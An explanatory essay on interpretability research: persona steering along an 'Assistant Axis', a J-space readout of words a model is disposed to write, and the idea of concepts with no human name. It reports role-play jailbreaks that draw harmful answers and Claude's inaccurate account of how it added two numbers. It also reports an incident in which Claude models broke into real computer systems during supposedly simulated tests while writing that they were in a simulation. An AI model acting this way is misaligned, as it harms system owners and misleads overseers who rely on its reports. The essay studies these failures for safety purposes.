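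Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles the models had fully adopted.

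Steering along this axis changed which character a model played. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it wrote about praying to the god of the code. Llama's and Gemma's output also became mystical and theatrical when they were steered far enough. A forecaster who knew that steering would make the model less like an assistant might have predicted that it would claim to be a software developer, but probably not that it would write about prayer.

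The axis also affects how easily people can get harmful answers by asking a model to play a harmful character. Such requests worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a role. To reduce this, Lu and colleagues limited how far a model could move away from the assistant, using this rule:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis the activations lie, and τ is the lowest value allowed. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 3 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 1 instead, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 3. Applying the rule to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

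Models also moved away from the assistant during conversations without anyone trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation. The three models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the assistant. A human consultant would normally remain a consultant when a client began to cry, so someone who has used an assistant only for coding could overestimate how stable its character is.

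A model's distance from the assistant character doesn't identify the character it has moved to. Qwen was about equally far from the assistant when playing angels and demons, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon. The further a model had moved from the assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52.

To test whether the axis exists before assistant training, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with directions found in the tuned versions, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models more often spoke as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often as people with a religious purpose. Assistant training therefore seems to have built on a helpful human character that was already there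 and added new associations, such as being an AI. This fits the persona selection model well, although an analysis that started from the base models might have grouped their characters differently.

### Words in the J-space

A persona vector shows that a trait is active but not what the model is working out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps, developed mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the model's activations that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. Comparing the model's current activations with these directions gives a list of words it is disposed to write, even if it never writes them. The researchers call this part of the activations the J-space,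 after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in the J-space, though it is not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements in 50 problems with an unstated intermediate step produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Someone who imagined working out the answer would have predicted both the intermediate step and the effect of changing it.

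Emotion words also appear in the J-space. In tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, "panic" sometimes appeared there when the model's output did not mention it. After assistant training, words for reactions such as empathy also appeared while a model was still reading the user's message. This is better evidence than the anxious writing viewers noticed when a Gemini model played Pokémon, because it doesn't depend on the model's tone. But a word like "panic" could stand for the assistant's own reaction, a user's state or the kind of story the model is continuing. Researchers would have to change the word in the J-space and see whether the model then behaved more calmly.

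When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions in some of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the model's accounts of its own experience became mechanical and detached. Its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, so this result is not evidence that the model has experiences.

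Another result resembles people's tendency to think of a white bear when they try not to. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. But merely mentioning the concept could have almost as strong an effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. The simplest explanation is therefore that the model had just read the word, whereas the human difficulty may have other causes.

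The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations. When it was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a passage, but it failed at most problems with an unstated intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between what people do automatically and what they have to think about. The comparison helps with the example of spiders and ants, but it is less useful for predicting whether a new task will need the J-space, which the researchers say they cannot do in general.

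### Adding 36 and 59

Some of a model's internal processes are unlike any it describes in its explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model estimated the size of the total and, at the same time, worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9.

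If the rough estimate puts the total somewhere from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95, because any ten whole numbers in a row contain exactly one that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry anything. If the estimate were less precise, such as 80 to 99, both 85 and 95 would fit, and the model could easily be wrong by ten.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. That is how people explain addition, and the model could have learned the explanation from their writing separately from learning to add. Someone who believed it might also predict the wrong errors. A child who forgets to carry will write 85, and will make this kind of mistake only when there is something to carry. A model whose rough estimate is slightly off could write 85 or 105, and could make a similar mistake with 32 + 41. (This is what one would expect from the two routes,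 and counting the model's actual errors would be a way to check it.)

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap between Sonnet 4.5's behaviour and its reports. They gave it passages with lines of roughly equal length and had it either continue the text or give the line length. When it continued one passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any J-space number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't affect where the line ended. When they asked for the line length, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. Across eleven passages, such replacements reliably changed the reported length but not the position of the line breaks.

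The model's reports can still be accurate about other things. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was in the J-space before the model said it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" there, the model said "Rugby". It also helps to ask the model to write out its steps before it answers, because an explanation given afterwards plays no part in producing the answer. On school maths problems, suppressing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps, apparently because it could use them instead of holding the steps internally.

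Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Anthropic investigation of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even after it had seen substantial evidence that it was on the real internet. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against deciding what the model believed just from what it wrote.

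### Distinctions without a human name

People can understand Claude's method of addition once someone explains it, but Pierucci and colleagues consider the possibility that a model also uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". Researchers might find such a distinction in the activations, measure it and show that it affects the model's answers, yet never be able to say what it means.

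Part of their case is a counting argument in which a property of a network is any set of its possible internal states. "The model is continuing a love letter" is one such set, and so is any arbitrary collection of states. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so they could all be put in an endless numbered list. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are too many sets of states for such a list, so some properties have no description.

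Real networks have a finite number of states, but most of their properties still have no short description. A row of ten light switches, for example, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. If each set of states counts as a property, the row has 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 symbols, so nearly all of these properties need longer descriptions. That does not mean the light switches have alien concepts.

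Pierucci and colleagues accept that the argument shows only that there is room for distinctions people can't express, and that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and a trained model may never use them. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the model's computation. Experiments are needed to find out whether any trained model has such a representation with no human equivalent.

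The examples Pierucci and colleagues give are hypothetical. One is the point halfway between a model's activations for love and its activations for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove. That point exists, as does a point halfway between any two places on a map, but it would matter only if the model used it, for instance if moving the activations there changed the model's answers in a consistent way. They don't claim to have found such a case, and they say explicitly that the Mythos incident isn't one.

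The discoveries that come closest still seem to have human explanations. Pierucci and colleagues cite work showing that models can arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate with them. Few people would have guessed that, but anyone who has used a clock can understand it. In subliminal learning, a preference for owls passed from one model to another through numbers. No reader could recognise the signal in those numbers, but the preference it carried was an ordinary one.

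More than 90% of the variation in activations lies outside the J-space, which means that the model isn't ready to put this information into words. It doesn't show that the model uses concepts people lack. Much of the information seems to concern grammar and routine matters such as line length, for which people already have concepts. Many familiar ideas also need more than one token, and the method has no single direction for them. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.

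Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some of the words that appear in the J-space. They say these words may be noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. Only the last would support the view of Pierucci and colleagues, and nobody yet knows how common it is.

### Searching without human labels

Current methods are much better at finding human concepts than at finding anything else, so they could miss other concepts even if a model had many of them. Researchers build a persona vector from a description of a trait. Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, which they had developed with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, so the main direction they found could only be one that divides those roles. Gurnee and colleagues could read only words in the model's vocabulary.

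If adding an "evil" direction makes a model recommend crimes, the steering experiment shows that the direction affects behaviour, regardless of what else the model contains. But researchers choose which traits to look for, so even a hundred successful searches for human traits wouldn't show that most of a model's activity is human-like.

Wang and colleagues' sparse autoencoder depended less on human labels because it learned its features before anyone named them. It didn't remove the problem, though, because the researchers then kept the features that affected a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which features that seemed meaningful had little effect on what the model computed, so a convincing name is not enough to show that a feature matters.

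One proposal is to test patterns inside a model before trying to describe them in human terms. Researchers would first look for patterns that recur across many texts, without assuming what they mean. They would then alter each pattern and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Next, they would decide what effect to look for and repeat the test on new texts. A pattern would be a good candidate for a xeno-representation if its effects stayed the same but every description of it failed.

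Researchers could estimate how often this happens by picking 200 features at random from those shown to affect a model's answers. One group of people would describe each feature after seeing some of the texts that activate it, and a second group would use the descriptions to predict which new texts will do so. If the descriptions work for 150 features, researchers could then examine the other 50 more closely. Some of the 50 might be artefacts of the autoencoder. Others might need an expert or a description nobody has thought of yet, just as the circle of weekdays could have looked meaningless until someone recognised it. The share of features beyond human understanding could therefore be lower than 25%.

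No experiment can prove that people will never find a concept for a pattern inside a model, but prediction may not require one. If an unnamed pattern reliably appears just before an assistant abandons a task, the assistant's developers can use it as a warning. Ordinary users can't do this because they see only the conversation.
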